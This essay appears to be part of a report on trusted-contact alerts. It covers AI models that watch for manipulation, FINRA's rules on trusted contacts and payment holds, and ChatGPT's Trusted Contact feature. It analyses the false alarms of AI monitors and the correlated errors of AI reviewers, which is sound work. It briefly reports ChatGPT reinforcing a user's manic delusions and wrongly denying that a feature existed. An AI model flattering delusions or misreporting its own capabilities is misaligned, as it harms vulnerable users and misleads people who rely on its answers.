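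Phone data have been less accurate. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder*, tracked the locations of 28 patients over 10,213 days, which included 20 manic or hypomanic episodes. They took a method factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of its normal range and applied it to measures such as how many different places a patient visited. No measure reached 70% on both sensitivity (the share of real episodes detected) and specificity (the share of healthy days that raised no alarm). The review *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes a year-long study in which the only phone-use signals that distinguished the weeks before mania were missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls. A separate analysis found no difference in social phone use during manic episodes.

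*Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* (Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert, 2026) notes that observational studies have reported more than 95% accuracy in predicting new episodes, yet every randomized trial that used such data to predict and prevent them has failed. The paper gives several reasons. Many studies last about 12 weeks, which is too short for most patients to fall ill. Researchers may also test thousands of possible signals, some of which will match by chance. And some analyses calculate a patient's normal behavior from the whole study period, including weeks after the supposed prediction. Ruth's assistant would have to work without that later data from its first day, because it can only compare her with the past.

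### How many alerts would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Nobody knows how many users of AI assistants are being manipulated, but suppose, for illustration, that 0.2% are in a given month, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 200 are being manipulated, and the detector flags 160 of them. It also flags 1,996 of the other 99,800. Only 160 of the 2,156 alerts, or about 7%, are correct.

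If *p* is the share of users who are being manipulated, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the false alarm rate matters much more than the sensitivity. Adnan and colleagues' detector has a sensitivity of 98.4% and a false alarm rate of 2.7%. In their test, where almost half the conversations were scams, 97% of its alerts were correct. If only 0.2% of conversations were scams, about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

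False alarms also add up over time. If each month were independent, a 2% monthly rate would mean that about a fifth of unaffected users set off at least one alert in a year. In practice, some people would set off many and others none, because a sociable, generous person like Ruth looks suspicious to the AI every month.

One remedy is to have a second reviewer check each alert before it goes out. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct alerts and only 5% of the false ones. That leaves 144 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so 59% are correct, and the two stages together still catch 72% of the people being manipulated. These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is unlikely if both read the same messages. Whatever made Ruth's friendship look sinister to the detector may well look sinister to the reviewer too.

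Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means they are unrelated. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models had an average error correlation of 0.21. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

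These correlations can be added to the example. If two reviewers have false alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both will wrongly flag an unaffected user with probability *f*₁*f*₂ + *r*√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)). With rates of 2% and 5%, both would wrongly flag 0.1% of unaffected users if their errors were independent, and 0.74% if the correlation were 0.21. The table applies the same correction to the cases that both reviewers miss.

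| Illustrative case, per 100,000 users | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Share of manipulated users caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% manipulated, detector alone | 160 | 1,996 | 7% | 80% |
| With an independent second review | 144 | 100 | 59% | 72% |
| With a second review, correlation 0.07 | 146 | 313 | 32% | 73% |
| With a second review, correlation 0.21 | 149 | 739 | 17% | 75% |
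| With a second review, correlation 0.56 | 157 | 1,805 | 8% | 79% |
| 2% manipulated, detector alone | 1,600 | 1,960 | 45% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second review achieves almost nothing. Errors in spotting manipulation might be more or less correlated than errors in comparing answers, so these rows only show how quickly the benefit can disappear. The row for 0.07 uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between a leading model and a smaller one. A reviewer that works differently is therefore worth having, although a weaker model will also make more mistakes. Human reviewers, whom OpenAI uses for Trusted Contact, may also err in different ways, but if they see only the text that the detector saw, it may fool them too. Someone with other information would be a better check. Ruth's niece, for example, could ask to meet the new friends and might learn things that aren't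 in the text.

The last row shows that accuracy also depends on who enrolls. If the people who sign up are ten times as likely to be manipulated, perhaps because many of them have lost money to a fraudster before, only 45% of the alerts from the detector alone would be correct. Ruth's clause is therefore sensible to forbid her niece and her neighbor from treating a warning as proof.

Ruth's rule that two signs must appear within a month should also reduce false alarms, but only to the extent that the signs are independent. If she joins a church, for example, she may set off two signs for one innocent reason, by missing her Sunday calls to attend services and by sending $600 to a missionary she has never met.

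### Innocent lookalikes

Better models will solve part of this problem. Some manipulation depends on a lie that an assistant can check, such as a stolen photograph or an investment firm that does not exist. When Adnan and colleagues removed the part of their system that verifies phone numbers, links and company names, false alarms rose from 2.7% to 6.7%. A more capable assistant could check much more than these.

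But often there is no such lie. A woman preparing to leave a violent husband may open a secret bank account, stop answering her relatives, confide in a new friend and pay a stranger a deposit on a room. A man who changes his religion may drop old friends, give money to his new congregation and hide all of it from his parents. People under the influence of a controlling partner or a cult also make new friends, withdraw from family and keep secrets. A false alarm could seriously harm the woman, because the relative who receives it might tell her husband.

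A very good model with access to every message could still distinguish many of these cases. It might notice that the new friend encourages the woman to talk to her sister, while a manipulator would discourage it. Developers would have to train and test such a model on relationships that someone has already labeled as manipulative or not, and people disagree about those labels. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 475 posts from an online forum for relationship advice. The models found partner violence in 12% to 40% of the posts, depending on the model and the genders in the story. Llama 4 found it in 40% when both partners were women, but in 31% when the researchers changed only the victim into a man. The researchers had no correct labels to compare the results with, so they could not say which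 model was most accurate.

Human judges have the same difficulty. *CLAIM* (2025), which presents a system for analyzing manipulation in courtrooms, asked annotators to label the techniques used in 100 dialogues. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then kept only the dialogues on which a majority agreed. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators to label 9,401 conversations, mostly from web videos, and kept 5,000 after filtering out low-quality labels. Such filtering is a reasonable way to build a clean test, but it tends to remove the disputed cases. A model could score very well on what remains and still be no help with the convert, whose parents and congregation disagree about him.

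Gao and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state for the manipulator's benefit. Under this definition, whether the convert is being manipulated depends on whether the congregation is acting for its own good or for his. Its members may sincerely believe they are saving his soul, and his parents might accept that and still say the congregation has manipulated him. To settle the disagreement, the parents and the congregation would have to agree on what makes a change of values legitimate, which they could not learn from more data about his messages.

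For Ruth, this is a reason to have the assistant call her niece only for the events and changes of habit that Ruth wrote down herself. If a model flags a friendship as possibly manipulative but none of those has occurred, the assistant could raise it with Ruth alone. She would then lose some protection against a manipulator who never asks for money and never makes her miss a Sunday call.

### People with no reason to enroll

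All of this assumes the principal has thought of signing up. P, the patient with bipolar disorder, could use past episodes to list his warning signs. Ruth has at least heard of people who lost their savings to a false friend. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), the psychiatrists Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard describe someone with much less knowledge or experience to draw on.

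Their patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, and gradually turned to it for advice on self-development and other deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

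*Chatbots and delusions* suggests several ways a chatbot might bring on mania, including encouraging an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts and keeping the user awake. A single case cannot show that the chatbot brought on this man's mania, because a first manic episode can occur at his age without one. The episode also came with so little warning that neither he nor his doctor could have drawn up a list like P's before those eight weeks. The clearest evidence was in his conversations with the AI, which was itself part of the problem, and those conversations may be what a user is least willing to share.

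If a service enrolls only people with a known risk, a larger share of its alerts will be correct, but it will leave him out. A service that invites everybody could include him, but it would raise more false alarms for each person it helps. Even then, he would have had to accept the invitation while he was well, and a healthy student busy with his thesis would probably have skipped it.

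## Choosing the contact, and the power to delay: the brokerage rules

Once Ruth's assistant has a warning to pass on, someone has to receive it, and a payment may have to wait while that person acts. American brokerages already have rules for both, set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that regulates its member brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rule 4512 covers trusted contacts, and Rule 2165 covers holds. Ruth can refuse to name a contact, but because she is 70, her brokerage can hold a suspicious withdrawal even if she never agreed to such holds.

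### Naming a contact

When a brokerage opens an account for an ordinary customer, Rule 4512 requires it to make a reasonable effort to get the name and details of a trusted contact. Asking on the application form is enough, and the firm may open the account even if the customer leaves the question blank. The contact can be any adult, including someone who already has the power to trade on the account.

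The firm must tell the customer in writing what it may discuss with the contact. FINRA's FAQ for firms lists possible financial exploitation, the customer's contact details and health, and the identity of any guardian, executor, trustee or holder of a power of attorney. So a brokerage might call Ruth's niece about a strange withdrawal, or because Ruth has stopped answering the phone or seems to be developing dementia. Ruth's own document is narrower, since her assistant may call only about the signs she listed. Neither arrangement gives the niece any authority, so she can ask Ruth about a transfer but cannot stop it.

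According to an investor survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, published in January 2026, 42% of investors had named a trusted contact in 2024, up from 38% in 2021. Of the 53% who had not, 49% said they would be willing to. If they all did, about two-thirds of investors would have a contact. Among those without one, 81% did not remember anyone asking them, so many may never have noticed the question.

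To persuade more customers to name someone, FINRA wants to let firms say "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact person." In SIFMA's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), a comment letter, the brokerages' trade association welcomed the idea because customers understand the familiar term more easily. The state securities regulators were more doubtful. In NASAA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), they point out that people may think a firm would call an emergency contact only in a medical emergency, and may not want the same person to hear about their money. Ruth, for example, might be glad for a hospital to call her brother, but her document forbids her assistant to tell him anything. The new term could therefore lead more customers to name a contact while making it less clear what they have agreed to. A law school clinic that represents defrauded investors informally surveyed some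 of its clients and reports, in Cardozo Clinic's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, that they cared less about the term than about understanding how a contact could help them. A clear explanation would also make their consent more meaningful.

### How a hold works

Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Ruth qualifies by age alone. P, the former electrician with bipolar disorder, is 48, but an American brokerage could probably treat him as covered during a manic episode, because the impairment can be temporary. It could then hold a transfer to one of the people who rob him, but the rule would not let it stop him from squandering the money himself, because it applies only when someone else is exploiting the customer.

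Firms never have to place a hold. The rule is a safe harbor, so a firm that follows its steps does not break certain other FINRA rules by delaying a customer's order.

Suppose Ruth asks her brokerage to wire $40,000 to a new friend who says he needs an operation. The firm may hold the transfer if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting Ruth, has done so, or is trying or about to. Someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role must make that decision, so her broker cannot do it alone. The firm must still let through any payment it has no such reason to suspect, such as her electricity bill. Within two business days, it must tell Ruth, anyone else authorized to use the account, and her trusted contact, if she has one, about the hold and the reason for it. A voicemail or an email is enough.

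How long the hold can last depends on what the firm does next.

| Stage | Longest total hold | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| First hold | 15 business days (3 weeks) | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer |
| First extension | 25 business days (5 weeks) | An internal review that supports the belief |
| Second extension | 55 business days (11 weeks) | A report to a state regulator, another agency or a court |
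| Three more extensions, proposed in 2026 | 145 business days (29 weeks) | The same belief, and no answer from the authority after reasonable efforts to get one |

A state agency or court can end the hold early or extend it, and an agency can ask for more time by telephone. None of this depends on Ruth's consent or on any doubt about her decision-making capacity. The hold would also override the three-day limit in her own document, which binds her assistant but not the brokerage.

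Firms mostly decide for themselves what counts as a "reasonable belief". NASAA fears that they will judge similar cases differently, and asks FINRA for examples. The Cardozo Clinic suggests some for the shorter holds that FINRA has proposed for all customers. A first transfer to a newly linked account could justify a delay unless there was evidence to the contrary, and so could a transfer above a limit the customer had set. Ruth's $500 and $2,000 limits work in much the same way. The clinic also asks FINRA to confirm that an alert from an algorithm can be enough to justify a delay, even if nobody has spoken to the customer. This seems reasonable for a delay of a few days, but with so many false alarms likely, an alert alone would be a poor reason to keep Ruth's money from her for eleven weeks.

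### When the contact may be the exploiter

A firm that places a hold is supposed to notify the trusted contact and anyone else with authority over the account. While it investigates, it may leave out anyone it reasonably suspects of taking the money. If the investigation clears that person, the firm should tell them about the hold.

The exception helps only if the firm suspects the right person. If Ruth had named a new friend who seemed respectable, the brokerage would tell him within two days that it was holding the transfer and why, and he could help her prepare a better explanation. If the brokerage did suspect him, it would not notify him, but it would have nobody else in Ruth's life to notify unless she had named a second contact or given someone authority over the account. NASAA suggests that firms allow or encourage a second contact, in case both the customer and the first contact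 are unavailable or compromised. If the firm can reach neither contact, it could take its concerns to a supervisor or the authorities.

Refusing to name anyone does not guarantee privacy either. FINRA notes that some account agreements let the brokerage call a relative or someone "reasonably associated" with the customer if it suspects exploitation and has no contact on file. Some states, including Arkansas and Alabama, have similar laws. If Ruth leaves the line blank, a brokerage that suspects exploitation might still call her brother.

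Her assistant needs a similar exception, but it should be harder to use. The assistant reads her new friends' messages, and they might accuse her niece of theft so that it stops calling the niece. If it could drop a contact on suspicion alone, the people it was watching for could choose who was warned. It should therefore have to tell the other contact and Ruth's lawyer whenever it leaves someone out, and explain why.

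### Do contacts and holds prevent losses?

FINRA credits trusted contacts and holds with helping firms respond before customers suffer ruinous losses, but it doesn't estimate how much money they have saved. It also says it cannot estimate the indirect costs, such as missed investments and customers who leave in annoyance. The research it cites supports the general idea of a pause. In one experiment, people in a heightened emotional state reported a greater intention to buy falsely advertised items. In a survey of 1,375 people who had reported scams, those who already knew about such frauds were less likely to be deceived. Neither study tested a hold or a call to a relative.

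The Cardozo Clinic offers more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. It believes that calling a trusted contact would probably have prevented most of the frauds it has seen, and would at least have reduced the damage. Its cases suggest that whether a call helps depends on what the customer believes at the time.

Someone using an unfamiliar device took over the account of one client, a young investor, and made transfers from it, one of them at 3 a.m. Another client, a retiree, searched online for his brokerage's phone number and reached an impostor, who took control of his device and talked him into two transfers of $5,000. He became suspicious within minutes but could not reach a live person at the real firm. A short delay would very likely have saved the money in both cases, since the young investor had never ordered the transfers and the retiree soon wanted to stop his.

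The third case is closer to Ruth's. A fraudster contacted a 78-year-old woman in Brooklyn through WhatsApp, in her native language, and gradually persuaded her to invest on what looked like a real trading platform. She used her savings first, then a few months later moved money out of her brokerage account while her broker was on vacation. She lost more than $155,000, including money she had saved over decades for a daughter with disabilities. The clinic thinks the fraud would probably have failed if her broker and her other daughter had been able to talk to her and show her how to check the platform.

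They might well have succeeded, because they could have shown her that the platform was fake. But Ruth's friends may never tell a lie that anyone can check. A captured principal may also expect her relatives to object, and have an answer ready. The clinic's cases therefore support using holds against deception, but they are much weaker evidence that holds will work once someone's loyalties have changed. FINRA could get better evidence by asking firms how many customers gave up the transfer after a hold, how many insisted on it and how many of those later reported a loss, and whether these figures differed when a trusted contact had spoken to the customer.

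### The 2026 proposals

In its January notice, FINRA proposed a new Rule 2166, which would allow a short delay, or "speed bump," for adult customers of any age if the firm reasonably believes the customer is the target of fraud. The delay would give the firm time to reach the customer away from the fraudster's influence and explain how such schemes work. Fraud here means a third party's deceptive scheme that leads to a request based on false or misleading information. A congregation's sincere request for a convert's savings would probably fall outside this definition, even if his parents thought the congregation had manipulated him.

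The notice proposed a limit of five business days. FINRA had considered ten, which would leave time for an in-person meeting, but chose five out of concern for customers' autonomy and the possible cost to their investments. SIFMA asked for at least ten, because customers sometimes take more than five business days to answer and may not be persuaded in the first conversation. It also argued for up to 60 days, because firms can sometimes recall fraudulent bank transfers for that long. The proposal that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC on August 13 allows ten business days. It also contains the longer holds for older and vulnerable customers and the term "emergency contact."

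Comments to the SEC were due by September 30, and the proposal was still pending when FINRA updated its policy agenda on October 12. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten releases issued between October 15 and November 23, and none is a decision on the proposal. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publication in the Federal Register to decide, so it may not do so until spring 2027.

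The case for the longer holds is that investigations can take a long time. In a 2020 FINRA survey, 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve at least one matter within 25 business days. State adult protective services agencies investigate the abuse of older and vulnerable adults. Their typical investigation takes 36 days nationally but 113 in Washington State, according to federal figures cited by Cardozo Clinic.

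NASAA asks FINRA for data to justify the longer limit and cites comments it received in 2015 while drafting a model law on the subject. Commenters warned of bounced checks and interrupted medical care, and some older people said they had split or stopped their medication when funds were delayed. Allowing ordinary bills through would prevent some of this, but not if the firm mistakes a legitimate expense for fraud. The condition for each new extension could also harm Ruth. If the $40,000 really was for a friend's operation, she could lose access to it for more than six months largely because an agency had not replied.

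### Should firms have to tell the contact?

The January version of Rule 2166 would require a firm to notify the trusted contact within two business days of placing a delay, as Rule 2165 already does. SIFMA wants the notice to be optional when the customer shows no sign of vulnerability. It says that fraud against customers in general is much more common than exploitation of older or vulnerable ones, and that firms often resolve it just by telling the customer. Calling someone else could slow things down, and customers might resent the intrusion into their finances and become less willing to name a contact.

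NASAA considers the two-day requirement reasonable and wants more informative notices. For instance, the firm could say whether it was worried about an unusually large withdrawal, a new destination for the money or an unfamiliar device. That would help Ruth's niece ask a useful question, though she would also learn more about Ruth's affairs.

A distinction from Cardozo Clinic makes the disagreement easier to settle. In what it calls actor-concealed fraud, such as the use of a stolen password, the customer does not know about the transfer. In induced fraud, a deceived customer orders it. SIFMA's argument is good for the first kind, because the customer will say "that wasn't me" and the firm will know the transfer is fraudulent. It is much weaker for the second, because someone has already persuaded the customer that the transfer is a good idea. The firm could call the customer first and bring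 in the contact only if the customer defended a transfer that still looked suspicious. Ruth's document already follows this order.

Other commenters objected to the delay itself. In *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, Yon (2026), an individual investor, supported protection from fraud but feared that firms would use the rules for "unjustified interference." InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports that the association, another industry group, accepted short delays but opposed months-long freezes and intrusive data collection. The Cardozo Clinic would let customers set their own transfer limits and, where appropriate, opt out of safeguards beyond a required minimum. That comes closest to what Ruth is doing. The opt-out would respect customers who dislike being checked on, but a manipulator could talk a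 customer into using it.

SIFMA also asks FINRA to exempt complaints about these holds from the usual reporting rules, or at least to keep them off individual brokers' records. It says that brokers do not decide whether to place a hold, and that they may hesitate to report a concern if doing so could put a complaint on their record. That is a fair reason to keep the complaints off brokers' records, but if firms did not report them at all, FINRA would lose one of the few ways to find out how often firms delay legitimate payments.

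### How manipulators get around the rules

Scammers commonly create a false sense of urgency and isolate their victims, according to an FBI warning that FINRA quotes. A delay counters the urgency, and a trusted contact counters the isolation. A manipulator therefore has a reason to keep the victim's relatives from finding out, or to turn the victim against them beforehand. If Ruth already believes that her niece is jealous of her new friends, a worried call from the niece will seem to prove it.

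Another problem is that fraudsters can coach their victims. The Cardozo Clinic recommends that firms ask customers neutral questions during a delay, such as whether anyone has told them to move money urgently or keep the transaction confidential. These questions should help a customer who has not yet thought about such warning signs. But a fraudster who expects them can rehearse the answers with Ruth and tell her that the bank asks them only to discourage withdrawals. Her niece's questions are harder to prepare for because they follow no script. She could ask the name of the friend's sister, or suggest that she, Ruth and the friend have lunch.

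A customer can also take the money elsewhere. FINRA expects some customers to move their assets because they dislike holds, and a manipulator could encourage this. Firms can hold a request to transfer an entire account if they reasonably believe it is part of the exploitation, and FINRA says they may often warn another financial institution about a suspected fraud. But Rule 4512 applies to each account separately, and a trusted contact at one brokerage does not automatically become a contact at the next. FINRA reports that customers sometimes name a contact on one account and overlook their others, even at the same firm. Ruth's assistant handles all her payments, so it could notice money leaving through an account that had no contact, but it could not follow the money into an account she opened without telling it.

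Finally, a fraudster can impersonate someone in the arrangement. The retiree who called the fake support line thought he was talking to his brokerage. FINRA tells firms to make sure anyone asking for a customer's information is not a fraudster posing as, say, bank staff, and NASAA wants them to verify a contact's identity before disclosing anything. An AI assistant would need to be at least as careful. It should call the number Ruth's niece gave when Ruth signed the document, and ignore a later text message with a new one.

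### Whom Ruth should name

FINRA requires only that a contact be at least 18, so Ruth has to choose her own criteria. She should start with people she knew well before the new friends appeared, because they have some idea of what is normal for her and are less likely to be part of the problem. They must also be easy to reach and willing to ask an awkward question. The best candidate may be the person whose advice she has accepted before, even when she did not like it.

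Two contacts are better than one if they come from separate parts of Ruth's life, because a manipulator would have to charm or discredit both. If her niece and a cousin talk every day, they will probably hear the same stories and reach the same conclusion, just as two similar AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Her niece and her neighbor Walter are a better pair, because the niece knows Ruth's history and Walter can see who visits.

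Ideally, neither should be an heir. Any money Ruth gives to a new friend reduces what her heirs will inherit, so an heir may mistake a good friendship for fraud. An heir's warning is also easy to dismiss, because the friends can say that the niece is only after the money, and they will be partly right. FINRA Rule 3241 requires firms to address a similar conflict when a customer names a broker as a beneficiary, but no such rule covers trusted contacts. Still, heirs are often the people closest to the customer and have a strong reason to pay attention. If Ruth's niece is in her will, Ruth might still want her to know about a warning, but Walter or someone else with nothing to gain should hear of it first.

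A live-in partner is easy to reach but may be the person exerting the pressure. That risk also affects how someone signs up. Ruth has no partner, but she should be just as cautious about anyone who volunteers to be her contact.

NASAA and Cardozo Clinic both recommend confirming the choice of contact every year, since contacts die, move away or fall out with the person who named them. Ruth's yearly review can include this. Replacing a contact mid-year is riskier, because a manipulator would want that, so it should follow the same rules as canceling the arrangement.

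Assuming that her niece is not an heir, Ruth could add this to her document:

> *My contacts are my niece and Walter. My assistant will call them on the numbers written here. It will tell my niece what it has noticed, but tell Walter only that I might need a visit. If it has reason to suspect one of them, it may leave that person out, but it must tell the other one and my lawyer why. It may hold a payment for five business days, or for ten if neither of them has answered.*

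The last sentence still sets a firm limit, but it replaces the three days in her first draft, which could pass over a holiday weekend before anyone picked up the phone. Walter is told less than Ruth's niece because Ruth has to live next door to him, and he doesn't need to know the size of a payment to knock on her door. Ruth should talk to both of them before she signs, and tell them what she would like them to say if they are ever called.

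## Sending the alert: how ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

Ruth has chosen who should be warned, but she still has to decide how. Her assistant could speak to her first or call her niece first. Someone could check the alert before it goes out, and the alert could contain one sentence or a full account. OpenAI had to make the same choices for Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature it launched on May 7, 2026. That feature deals with suicide, and an alert about manipulation would require some different choices.

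### From invitation to notice

OpenAI describes Trusted Contact in its announcement, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and on a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. Adults can use this optional feature with a personal account, but not in a workspace shared with an employer or university. The user names one adult in the settings and gives that person's email address and, preferably, a phone number. ChatGPT then sends an invitation that explains the role. The invited person has a week to accept and does not need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or don't reply, the user can pick someone else.

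The alert process starts only when OpenAI's automated monitoring finds a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI tries to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

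The notice names the user and says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It asks the contact to reach out, links to advice, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It includes nothing the user wrote.

The trigger is less clear than the other steps. OpenAI's announcement referred to self-harm, but its help page now refers to suicide. OpenAI may have narrowed the trigger or only changed the wording. Some people injure themselves without wanting to die, and they cannot tell from these descriptions whether talking about it could lead to an alert. Someone who agrees to an alert in advance should be able to find out what will trigger it.

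### Parental alerts came first

Trusted Contact grew out of a feature for teenagers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. The company then introduced parental controls, as The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) recounts. OpenAI was already planning a version for adults. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which it published on September 2, listed "enabling connections to trusted contacts" as one of four areas of work.

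The parental alerts began on September 29, 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an automated system looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and trained people review what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepted that there would be false alarms but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

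That argument is weaker for adults. Parents are responsible for a 16-year-old and can usually expect to hear about a danger, but an adult's friend has no such right and can be told only what the adult has agreed to share. The adult version is therefore off until the user finds the setting and names someone.

OpenAI broadened its alerts for teenagers when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, letting parents choose to hear about other high-risk behavior too. The adult feature still covers only suicide. Before the adult feature launched, the technology news site Futurism asked whether signs of mania, delusion or psychosis would also lead to an alert. Judging by OpenAI's help page, they would not. If the student who developed mania while using ChatGPT had named a contact on the first day, that person would not have been alerted unless the student had talked about suicide. Nor would an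 alert go out if Ruth asked ChatGPT how to sell her bonds for a man she has never met.

No other major AI company appears to offer adults anything similar. The nearest equivalent may be an Instagram feature that Meta announced in February 2026, which alerts parents if a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Alerts to parents may soon become more common because Adam's Law, a California statute named after Raine, will require them from July 2027.

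### What is known about its use

OpenAI has not published enough data for outsiders to tell whether the feature prevents suicides. It has not disclosed how many people have named a contact, how many notices it has sent, how many were false alarms, how many emergencies it missed, how often reviewers finish within an hour, or what happened to users after a notice. A spokesperson told NPR only that the company had seen "good adoption."

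For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about the feature. She used ChatGPT but had never seen it mentioned there, and neither had her editor. A colleague then set up a new account and chose a voice, and still heard nothing about it. When the colleague asked directly, ChatGPT replied that it could not see such a feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed ones ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress.

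That is late for an advance agreement. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who have struggled with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to be able to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was less hopeful about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to give a friend this role.

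The case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, supports both views. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was before she died by suicide in February 2025. She had described it to ChatGPT in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. An alert could have warned her family when nobody else knew enough to do so. But Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and if it had, she would have had to sign up for it while hiding her condition from everyone she knew.

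The best public test of such alerts covered the version for teenagers, and the results were poor. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes a study by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The parent accounts received only a handful of alerts. None arrived within an hour, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI's 'ChatGPT For Teens' Unsafe?*. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the study is weak evidence about the detector. Even if the alerts did fail, the results do not show whether the software missed the conversations or the reviewers dismissed them.

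### Warning the user, reading the chat, informing the contact

OpenAI promises that if users receive no warning, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify their contact, so they don't have to wonder whether a friend who calls has been alerted. A warning also gives them a chance to call the friend first, which may be easier than answering a worried call. But a user who is warned may close the app or turn off the phone before anyone gets through, and someone who has learned which remarks lead to a warning may avoid them next time. Secret alerts would prevent the first problem but could make the second much worse, because users would never know when it was safe to talk.

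Human review reduces false alarms, because a reviewer may notice that the user is writing a novel or worrying about a friend. It also means that a stranger reads the conversation, even if the contact is never alerted. Futurism pointed out that some people confide in a chatbot because they do not want another person to know.

Review also takes a lot of work. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation in any given week that includes explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people. Suppose that 1% of users had a trusted contact, that they were at the same risk as everyone else, and that each case took ten minutes to review. Reviewers would receive about 80 cases an hour, and OpenAI would need 13 or 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or more than 1,300 if every user enrolled.

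The third decision is how much to tell the contact. A vague notice protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little to act on. With suicide this matters less than it might seem, because the contact should do much the same thing whatever the user wrote, and can do it without a transcript. In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI advises contacts to check in, listen, and ask plainly about suicide if they are worried. If they can't reach the user, it advises them to try another way, perhaps through someone else the user trusts, and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. But even a vague notice reveals that the user has been talking about suicide, and that may be the very thing a man wanted to hide from his mother.

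### What an alert about manipulation would need

Manipulation is usually slow and people may never agree that it took place, whereas suicide risk is acute and most people recognize it as an emergency. An alert about Ruth rarely has to go out within the hour, because her assistant can hold a payment while someone checks. A reviewer might well need longer than that, since reading a typical romance scam from Adnan and colleagues' test would take more than an hour at ten seconds a message.

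More time would not help a reviewer settle a disputed case like the convert's, because a stranger at an AI company has no special insight into whether his congregation manipulated him. But the reviewer could check whether Ruth sent $600 to someone new and missed three Sunday calls. A payment record and a list of calls would be enough for that, so the reviewer would not have to read her private messages. ChatGPT would need access to those records, because the feature currently relies on what users tell the chatbot.

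Manipulation also differs in that it involves someone who wants the alert to fail. If Ruth is already under a manipulator's influence, she may forward her assistant's warning to him within minutes. He could then coach her before her niece calls, or persuade her to call the niece first and say that all is well. Alerting the niece before Ruth would prevent this, but the assistant would then be reporting on Ruth behind her back. If the alarm were false, she would hear about it from a worried relative, without having had a chance to explain that the stranger was her roofer.

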